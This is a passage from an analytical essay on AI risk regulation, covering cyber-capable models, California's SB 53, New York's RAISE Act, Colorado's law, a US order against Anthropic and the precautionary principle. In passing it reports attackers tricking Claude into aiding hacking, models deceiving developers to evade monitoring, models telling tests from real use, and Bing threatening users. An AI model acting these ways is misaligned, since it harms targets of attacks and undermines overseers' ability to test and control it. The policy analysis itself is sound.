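The same skills help defenders, so greater capability doesn't translate directly into greater risk. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks with Mythos Preview and similar models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Both companies had early access through Anthropic, and Palo Alto Networks sells security services, so neither is neutral. The surge in recorded flaws is better evidence because these are real flaws that companies can now fix, whoever found them.

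*The AI arms race in cybersecurity has already started* (2026), a Fortune article from inside the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argues that AI currently favours defenders because they have the code, logs and history of their own systems, and a model works better with that information. The article says this holds only if defenders can use the tools first and on a large scale.

Many organisations can't install software patches quickly. A large company may fix a flaw in days, while a small hospital may run the old version for years. Once a patch is published, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and better AI models help them do this faster. Epoch AI expects that if models as capable as Mythos became widely available, companies would have to install patches much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning in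 December 2026, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Finding flaws also wouldn't have stopped the fake recruiter at Binance. The useful defences there were limits on what one engineer's computer could reach and what an internal AI tool was allowed to do. IBM's survey found that organisations that used AI extensively in security lost about $1.9 million less per breach than those that used none, but they may also have had bigger security budgets and better staff.

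### The proposed ban on malware systems

During the European Commission's 2025 consultation, one member state suggested considering a ban on AI built for writing or spreading malware, where the malware could damage critical infrastructure, breach databases or threaten fundamental rights. The Commission replied that existing EU laws seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, citing a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems and the Cyber Solidarity Act. It marked the idea for further monitoring.

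The directive is a good answer because it requires member states to criminalise hacking, as well as making or selling programs designed mainly for hacking if the maker intends criminal use. That would normally cover someone who builds an AI system to spread malware. The Cyber Solidarity Act is a weaker answer because it organises attack detection and response but doesn't forbid building anything.

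Legislators banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes even though member states already had to criminalise sharing such images. The Commission acknowledges that other laws may apply alongside the Act's bans without fully dealing with a risk. The test for a new rule is whether it reaches someone the old one misses.

A ban limited to systems intended for malware would reach few new people. It would let regulators order a product off the market and fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover without a criminal trial. That could help against a company selling hacking software more or less openly. It would do little against the groups blamed for the two main cases here, which operate from countries unlikely to extradite them. It also would not have covered Claude, which the attackers tricked, because Anthropic sells it for ordinary programming.

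The rules on general-purpose models add more, because their duties, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents, fall on companies that EU authorities can reach and don't depend on a criminal's intent. This might matter because in the 2025 campaign the developer, Anthropic, noticed the attackers, closed their accounts and warned the targets. It did so before the EU could enforce any such duty, so the case is better evidence that monitoring is useful than that a law is needed. A duty to monitor would matter most at companies that wouldn't otherwise do it, and it can't help against someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

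Lawmakers could also extend the safeguards rule in the deepfake ban to coding models that users can predictably get malware from. But adequate safeguards would be harder to define for code than for images, because security testers routinely write working exploits to prove that a flaw is real. A filter that blocked all requests for exploits would remove the ability that made Mythos Preview most useful to companies trying to fix their software.

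## Thresholds and lists in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on AI risk, so US risk categories come from the states and from federal officials. California defines a catastrophe by the number of people hurt or the cost of the damage. Colorado lists kinds of decisions, such as hiring, much as the EU does in Annex III. Federal officials have decided case by case which models a company may release.

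### The bill California's governor vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire an outside auditor, and it would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

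Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that it would impose strict standards on the simplest uses of a large model but miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing.

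The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by his office, California Senate District 11, he said that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write the bill. He was appealing to expert judgement, which outsiders can't easily check.

### The expert report of June 2025

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state produce the analysis he wanted, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which takes no position on any particular bill.

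Bommasani and colleagues argued that the science of testing AI was too immature for policymakers to rely only on observed harm, and that simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies should also count as evidence. As an example, they wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They didn't calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

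The comparison works for the severity of an attack but not for its probability. Physicists could predict a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory of how many people would attempt an attack with a chatbot's help, or how many would succeed.

Bommasani and colleagues were open about this uncertainty. Following the first *International AI Safety Report*, they sorted risks into two groups:

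| Strength of evidence | Risks |
|---|---|
| Clear and established | Scams, sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output, privacy violations |
| Unclear but growing | Large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control |

They added that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since their March draft, though much of the new material came from AI companies' own reports. Because the evidence was inconclusive, they recommended measures that would produce more evidence, such as published safety practices, outside testing, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. They also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk.

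### What SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

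- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

All three come from the group of risks with unclear evidence, so California wrote its catastrophe law for the harms it knew least about. The state had also acted on better-understood risks. Newsom said in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. The catastrophe law also applies a version of the marginal-risk test by excluding harm from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model (another name for a general-purpose model).

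Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, and SB 53 uses the same compute threshold. The main difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish explanations of what they are doing. A badly placed threshold therefore does less damage under SB 53. But a smaller, specialised model could still be dangerous and fall outside the law, and the legislature conceded in the law's findings that such models might need further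 legislation.

### Where 50 deaths and $1 billion came from

The damage figures changed from bill to bill:

| Version | Casualties | Damage | Cyberattacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Any the model conducts or assists |
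| SB 53, as signed | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Those without meaningful human oversight |

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explained that the high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". That is a reason to choose a large number, but it applies equally well to 30 deaths or 500. By the committee's September analysis, the threshold had fallen to 50. The committee listed more than a dozen changes that had narrowed the bill, but the list omits this one, which widened it.

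The committee said it chose those three kinds of conduct because each would once have required an expert. For biological weapons, it cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The committee didn't mention a comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise is evidence of what chatbots could provide but not of marginal risk, which was the committee's own test.

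The two damage figures appear roughly consistent with each other. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per victim, while the July figure of 100 gives $10 million. Both are in a plausible range, since the US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. This calculation is a reconstruction, and the published analyses contain nothing like it. It also ignores that the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

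The missing explanation is less important because the damage figures don't determine which companies have to comply. An engineered pandemic would far exceed either casualty figure, so a developer's plan would have to address it anyway. The revenue test has more practical effect, and the committee gave reasons for it. It proposed a $100 million threshold in July to spare smaller start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents. Neither reason concerns danger, and a well-funded company with few sales could train the most capable model in the world and have to disclose only the basic facts to the public.

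The wording about human oversight also matters more than the casualty figure. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 far exceeded the $1 billion threshold, but people planned and directed it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Neither would clearly count as a catastrophe under SB 53. The July wording included assisting in a cyberattack, so it might have covered an attack like either of them if the damage was large enough and a model had materially contributed.

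### What developers have to report

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury
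- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can include a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the enacted text wouldn't require a report, although the July version would have. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because trivial reports had made useful ones hard to find in earlier reporting systems. But when disasters are rare, most of the lessons come from near misses. American aviation regulators collect confidential safety reports from the industry for this reason.

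California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives each year, beginning on 1 January 2027, so there is no official public count yet for the law's first year. If the first summary included no catastrophes, that would be weak evidence that they are rare, because by the rule of three, one year without an event rules out only a rate above about three a year. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers won't be able to examine them.

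The companies' own publications are likely to be more informative in the short term. Large developers have to describe how they test for catastrophic risk, what they found and how much outsiders were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must explain why. They face civil penalties for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the new maximum is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

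### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

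New York's original RAISE Act bill had a $100 million training-cost test alongside the same compute threshold as California's SB 53. The final version adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also finds that it closely follows SB 53 in many respects. A shared definition makes compliance easier, but it isn't independent evidence that the threshold is in the right place.

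New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. MultiState notes that the New York law dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, both of which could have revealed problems that companies preferred not to report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators considered giving their attorney general a similar power over SB 53's scope but later removed it.

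### Colorado's list of decisions

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions". These were decisions with a major effect on someone's access to education, work, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal help or essential government services. Companies would have had to assess each system's impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

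The definition selects decisions by how much they matter to people, regardless of how often software gets them wrong. It resembles Annex III in this respect, and the two lists overlap heavily. The evidence for individual uses therefore probably has the same strengths and gaps. For example, hiring experiments establish bias in a model but not in the products employers use.

The law never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The replacement passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

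Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation and to the recommendations of a bipartisan legislative committee. It mentions the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its high-risk duties as signs of the same concern elsewhere. These arguments concern cost and political risk, and would apply even if hiring software discriminated more than legislators believed in 2024. Nobody could test them against experience, because no company had ever had to comply with the original act.

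Some of the argument for keeping a law rested on just as little data. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman argued that neither people nor technology should discriminate. He said he had once applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later as James and got the job, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. His experience resembles one pair of applications from a hiring audit, which can't separate the effect of a name from chance. He also didn't say that software had rejected him.

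Colorado's new law keeps the category of consequential decisions, which includes hiring and housing, but requires less of companies. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties on transparency and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It also provides for human review.

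The replacement drops the label "high-risk AI" and covers technology that uses personal data to "materially influence" a decision. This may avoid the problem that the Dutch cases raised for the EU, which is that a simple statistical score can do serious harm without clearly being AI.

### The order against Anthropic

Federal officials used a benchmark rather than a damage figure or a list. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skills. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model met the standard for special treatment, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order ruled out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI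 Oversight*.

Ten days later, before any of this was ready, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that week. Both models were available again on 1 July.

The only public explanation PYMNTS reports is "potential security concerns", and nobody has published a test result or a threshold the models crossed. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* and the accompanying discussion include a less charitable explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic after a long dispute over military uses of Claude. That is speculation, but it's hard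 to rule out without published reasons.

The legal basis was also doubtful. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a chatbot's future answers don't exist yet, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access isn't enough to count as an export. Officials might instead have put the models on a list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had scrapped the rule that created the relevant category.

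Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. The company said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Officials had reasonable grounds to act. Earlier tests by Britain's AI Security Institute had shown that a related model, Mythos Preview, could take over a weakly defended simulated network on its own. But that result had been public for two months, and it doesn't explain why officials acted on 12 June or what had changed by 1 July.

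### A secret framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents or say who had seen them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The public knows about the contents mainly through leaks. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) cites people who said that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks, and that companies and officials might disagree about which models qualify.

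American models that anyone can download are exempt. This is hard to justify on risk alone, because a developer can't withdraw a downloaded model or monitor its users. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to watch the strongest models without slowing American competitors to China's open models. Downloadable models also trail the best closed ones, but only by several months.

The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework in August and then sued. Allen (2026) explains the lawsuit in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), they include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government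 cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws and internal deliberations. It refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Two weeks before the refusal, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in his title. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes it as voluntary "in name only". Industry executives seem to agree, since they told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

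### Reasons, revisions and new evidence

| | California | Colorado | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Detailed for the types of risk, thin for the numbers | Mostly about the burden on companies | General security concerns |
| Who can move the line | The legislature, with yearly advice | The legislature | Officials, at any time |
| New evidence | Company risk reports, yearly incident summary | Notices to consumers, company records | Classified tests |

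California is the most open of the three. Readers can follow SB 53 from the veto through the expert report to the final text and see where the reasoning stops. Its thresholds will be slow to change, however. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. The department doesn't have to review the figures of 50 victims and $1 billion.

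Federal officials can move much faster. They acted three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, while California needed a year to replace a vetoed bill. Speed is an advantage because models' hacking skills are improving quickly. But officials who can reverse a decision within weeks, without explaining it, can also repeat a mistake without anyone noticing. Companies can't predict what will make a model subject to controls, and foreign governments can't learn from the decision.

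Colorado's law will probably produce little evidence about how well the software works, because it no longer requires yearly assessments. Its notices may still help, because they tell people that software was involved. An applicant who receives one has something to complain about, and a lawyer or regulator who sees many complaints has a reason to ask for the company's records.

The classified benchmark could be the best evidence, because it measures a dangerous skill directly, while California's compute threshold only approximates it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the list of covered models, the legal authority for reviewing them, or the number that failed. The AI Security Institute already publishes models' scores on its hacking tests and describes what the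 tests involve.

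## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting

Under the precautionary principle in EU law, authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is settled, but suspicion alone isn't enough. The leading judgments concern antibiotics in animal feed.

### The antibiotics cases

In December 1998 the EU's member states banned farmers from feeding four antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. The states feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, spread to people and make related medicines useless. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, challenged the ban. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld it in both cases on 11 September 2002, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

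The legal commentary *Precautionary Principle* explains that the court allowed authorities to act without "conclusive scientific evidence" that a risk is real, but not on "mere conjecture". They must first assess how likely and how serious the harm would be, as thoroughly as the circumstances permit. They also can't demand zero risk, because no product could meet that standard.

These requirements are less strict than they sound. In Pfizer's case, the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The court let the member states disagree with the committee because other research supported their concern. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on Alpharma's antibiotic although nobody had asked the committee about it. Judges look for obvious errors and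 leave politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Emergency dispatch and biological weapons

A court might not apply the precautionary principle to much of Annex III of the EU AI Act. The principle mainly protects health and the environment, whereas lawmakers listed uses such as hiring software mostly to protect rights. The principle is better suited to software that ranks emergency calls, because a mistake can kill someone.

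The European Commission's assessment was weak because it listed AI in emergency dispatch as high-risk without any indication of harm, although better evidence was available. In January 2021, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues published a randomised trial in which software alerted Copenhagen's dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests with alerts and 91% without them, which is no clear difference. One trial of one tool wouldn't have settled the matter, but it shows that the Commission could have done a more thorough assessment.

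The risk from biological weapons meets the court's test more easily. By July 2025, when the Code of Practice named them as a systemic risk, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on questions about their own specialities, and Anthropic had found that novices wrote much better plans with its model. Nobody had calculated the probability of an attack, but the test doesn't require a precise figure.

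One common argument for the category, that tests cannot rule out new models helping novices make such weapons, wouldn't satisfy the court by itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. No test can do so completely, so a regulator who relied on this argument alone would be demanding zero risk. The regulator also needs the positive results, and needs to keep checking them, because a precautionary measure is supposed to be provisional and the large laboratory trial published in 2026 found no clear benefit for novices on the core tasks.

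The risk that sounds more speculative therefore has better scientific evidence behind it. Emergency dispatch may still belong on the list, because the duties are moderate and the possible harm is death, but the Commission did less work to show that it belongs there.

### What each mistake would cost

The court's test leaves a wide range between conjecture and proof. How much evidence a regulator should require within that range depends on the consequences of being wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

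A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a rule costs C a year and would prevent harm of H a year if a suspected risk is real, which has probability p. A study will settle the question in one year. If the risk turns out not to exist, lawmakers will repeal the rule, but only after it has been in force for n years in total. Acting now is better than waiting for the study if:

p > nC / (H + (n − 1)C)

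The figures below are invented.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Years before repeal | Harm from waiting a year | Probability needed to justify acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | 1 | €1 billion | 1% |
| €10 million | 10 | €1 billion | 9% |
| €10 million | 10 | €10 billion | 1% |
| €1 million | 10 | €1 billion | 1% |

To justify a rule that lawmakers can't easily repeal, the harm must be about nine times as probable as for a rule they can drop after a year. The required probability falls back to 1% if the harm is ten times as large, for instance because it is irreversible, or if the rule costs a tenth as much. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about AI regulation, because they differ on whether an unnecessary rule or a failure to regulate would be easier to undo.

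The calculation assumes that waiting produces an answer. This is doubtful for the most capable models, because the report finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. If next year's study is as inconclusive as this year's, the regulator will face the same decision a year later.

### The case for waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against most precautionary restrictions meant to prevent catastrophes, such as licences for building powerful models. They expect AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, to change society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such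 as deepfakes.

Some researchers argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. An insurer can price car insurance from records of past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable records or rules, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a good reason to distrust a regulator who quotes a precise figure. But it doesn't make the probability low, and a regulator who does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if it is unstated.

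Regulators might respond to a speculative risk by first gathering more evidence, as astronomers did with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations, made at little cost, brought the figure close to zero, and nobody had to decide whether to deflect the asteroid. Observing AI is harder because the danger depends partly on what people decide to do with it, but some of the uncertainty is about facts that researchers can check.

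Another argument for waiting is that rules are hard to undo. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

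AI laws have so far been easier to change. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect. The European Union's 2026 amendments delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties and moved machinery into the group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. But lawmakers made these changes before companies had to comply. Companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that burdens new competitors.

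Supporters of waiting also argue that a rule's costs are certain and its benefits are not. Companies will certainly bear some cost, but its size can be as uncertain as the benefit. The Commission's estimate for the high-risk duties depended on an untested guess about how many systems the duties would cover. The more important difference is that companies know a rule affects them and can complain, whereas an applicant treated unfairly by software never learns that better software would have treated them fairly.

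The marginal-risk argument sets a higher bar. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Asking about marginal risk is sensible for any proposal and exposes weak evidence, such as a demonstration with no comparison group. But if lawmakers must have the answer before acting, they may be unable to get it in time, since even the largest laboratory trial on biology was out of date when it appeared. Outsiders also can't measure the marginal risk of a model without its safeguards unless the developer gives them access, so under Casado's rule a company could delay regulation by refusing.

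### When precaution needs a stronger reason

Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject precaution altogether. In their later essay, they say that a government measure needs a stronger justification the more of three features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated.
- It burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
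- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 had all three. The EU's duties on systemic risk have the first two, but legislators debated and passed them in the ordinary way, and they mostly require testing, safeguards and reporting. By this standard, the EU's duties need much less justification than the US order.

Kapoor and Narayanan instead recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage whatever its source. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report software flaws, and help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their systems. Such measures work even against attackers who use downloaded models, which no licence can control. But many organisations have to cooperate, and someone has to pay. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this, and that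 schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks in the meantime. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

### Whether catastrophes crowd out present harms

Many critics worry that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from discrimination, scams and other harms that people already suffer. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 members of the public. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

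This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion. But people can read a headline quickly and worry about two things at once. Legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so crowding out could still happen in lawmaking and regulation.

There are some signs that experts and officials are shifting their attention from everyday harms to risks from the most capable models. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, and referred readers to a United Nations panel for broader concerns. In the EU, the rules on general-purpose models started on time, while the high-risk duties, which deal mostly with everyday harms, started late.

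Neither case proves that work on catastrophic risks diverted resources from other risks. The EU's delay was due to late technical standards, and the amendments that introduced it also banned sexual deepfakes. A better test would compare the staff and money that regulators assign to each kind of risk.

### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it, partly because companies control much of what the public knows. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Companies also do much of the research. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

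The evidence is biased, but not always towards making AI look safe. A company may gain from making its model look powerful, as sceptics suspected when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and campaign groups attract support by finding harm. A regulator should therefore seek independent evidence rather than assume that the risks are worse than they look.

Another premise is that a good safety record can mislead. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes are weak evidence, since at the usual 95% confidence level they rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight. But Challenger's engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier flights, and some argued against the launch the night before. Managers overruled a warning based on evidence, so the accident is a better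 argument for reporting near misses than for acting without data.

Some harms also can't be undone. Nobody can recall an engineered virus after it has spread, and a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The table above shows how much irreversibility can lower the probability of harm a regulator needs before acting, but not which of many imaginable disasters to guard against. Restrictions can cause irreversible losses too, for example by delaying a medicine. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger argument for checks before a dangerous model becomes downloadable than for rules on scams, because a regulator can tighten a weak scam rule next year.

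Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had helped lead a tobacco company's campaign of denial, later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with tobacco fits some AI risks better than others. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was denying strong evidence. Evidence that strong exists for sexual deepfakes but not for biological attacks, where honest researchers still get conflicting results. Self-interested people can also be right that more evidence is needed.

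Tobacco is also a selective example, because early warnings sometimes turn out to be wrong. In 1977 Congress required warning labels on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Researchers later found that the mechanism behind the rats' cancer didn't apply to humans, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. The mistake probably did little harm, because people could still buy saccharin, but it took 23 years to correct.

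### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules such as bans, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information.

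They list 15 such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States had adopted one. They call the risk of extra paperwork practically negligible. That assessment is fair for model registration but not for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which combine paperwork with substantive requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

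Much of the other side agrees about process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat gathering evidence as a goal of AI policy, and they support transparency duties, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. Narayanan also co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) with Rishi Bommasani and 18 others. It argues that policy should help to generate scientific evidence as well as follow it. Casper and colleagues had criticised a 2024 version for setting vague goals and for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

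Some of these ideas are already law, at least on paper:

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55 of the AI Act) | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | Formally in force, but with almost nothing to cover until December 2027 |
| OECD's common framework for incident reports | Voluntary |
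| Stricter safeguards when test results cross a limit | In force in part; companies set the limits |

### Duties triggered by test results

Under a result-triggered duty, a developer agrees in advance on what it will do if a test shows a dangerous capability. It might promise not to release a model that gives experts a certain level of help with a weapon until it has added specified safeguards. People who want to wait for evidence can accept this because the developer bears the burden only once there is evidence, and those who want to act early can accept it because nobody has to start a political debate after the result arrives.

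Twelve companies published or updated plans of this kind in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU's Code of Practice now requires signatories to define risk levels by what a model can do, and California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. But the law doesn't specify the test or the score, so a company under commercial pressure can choose an easier test or raise its limit.

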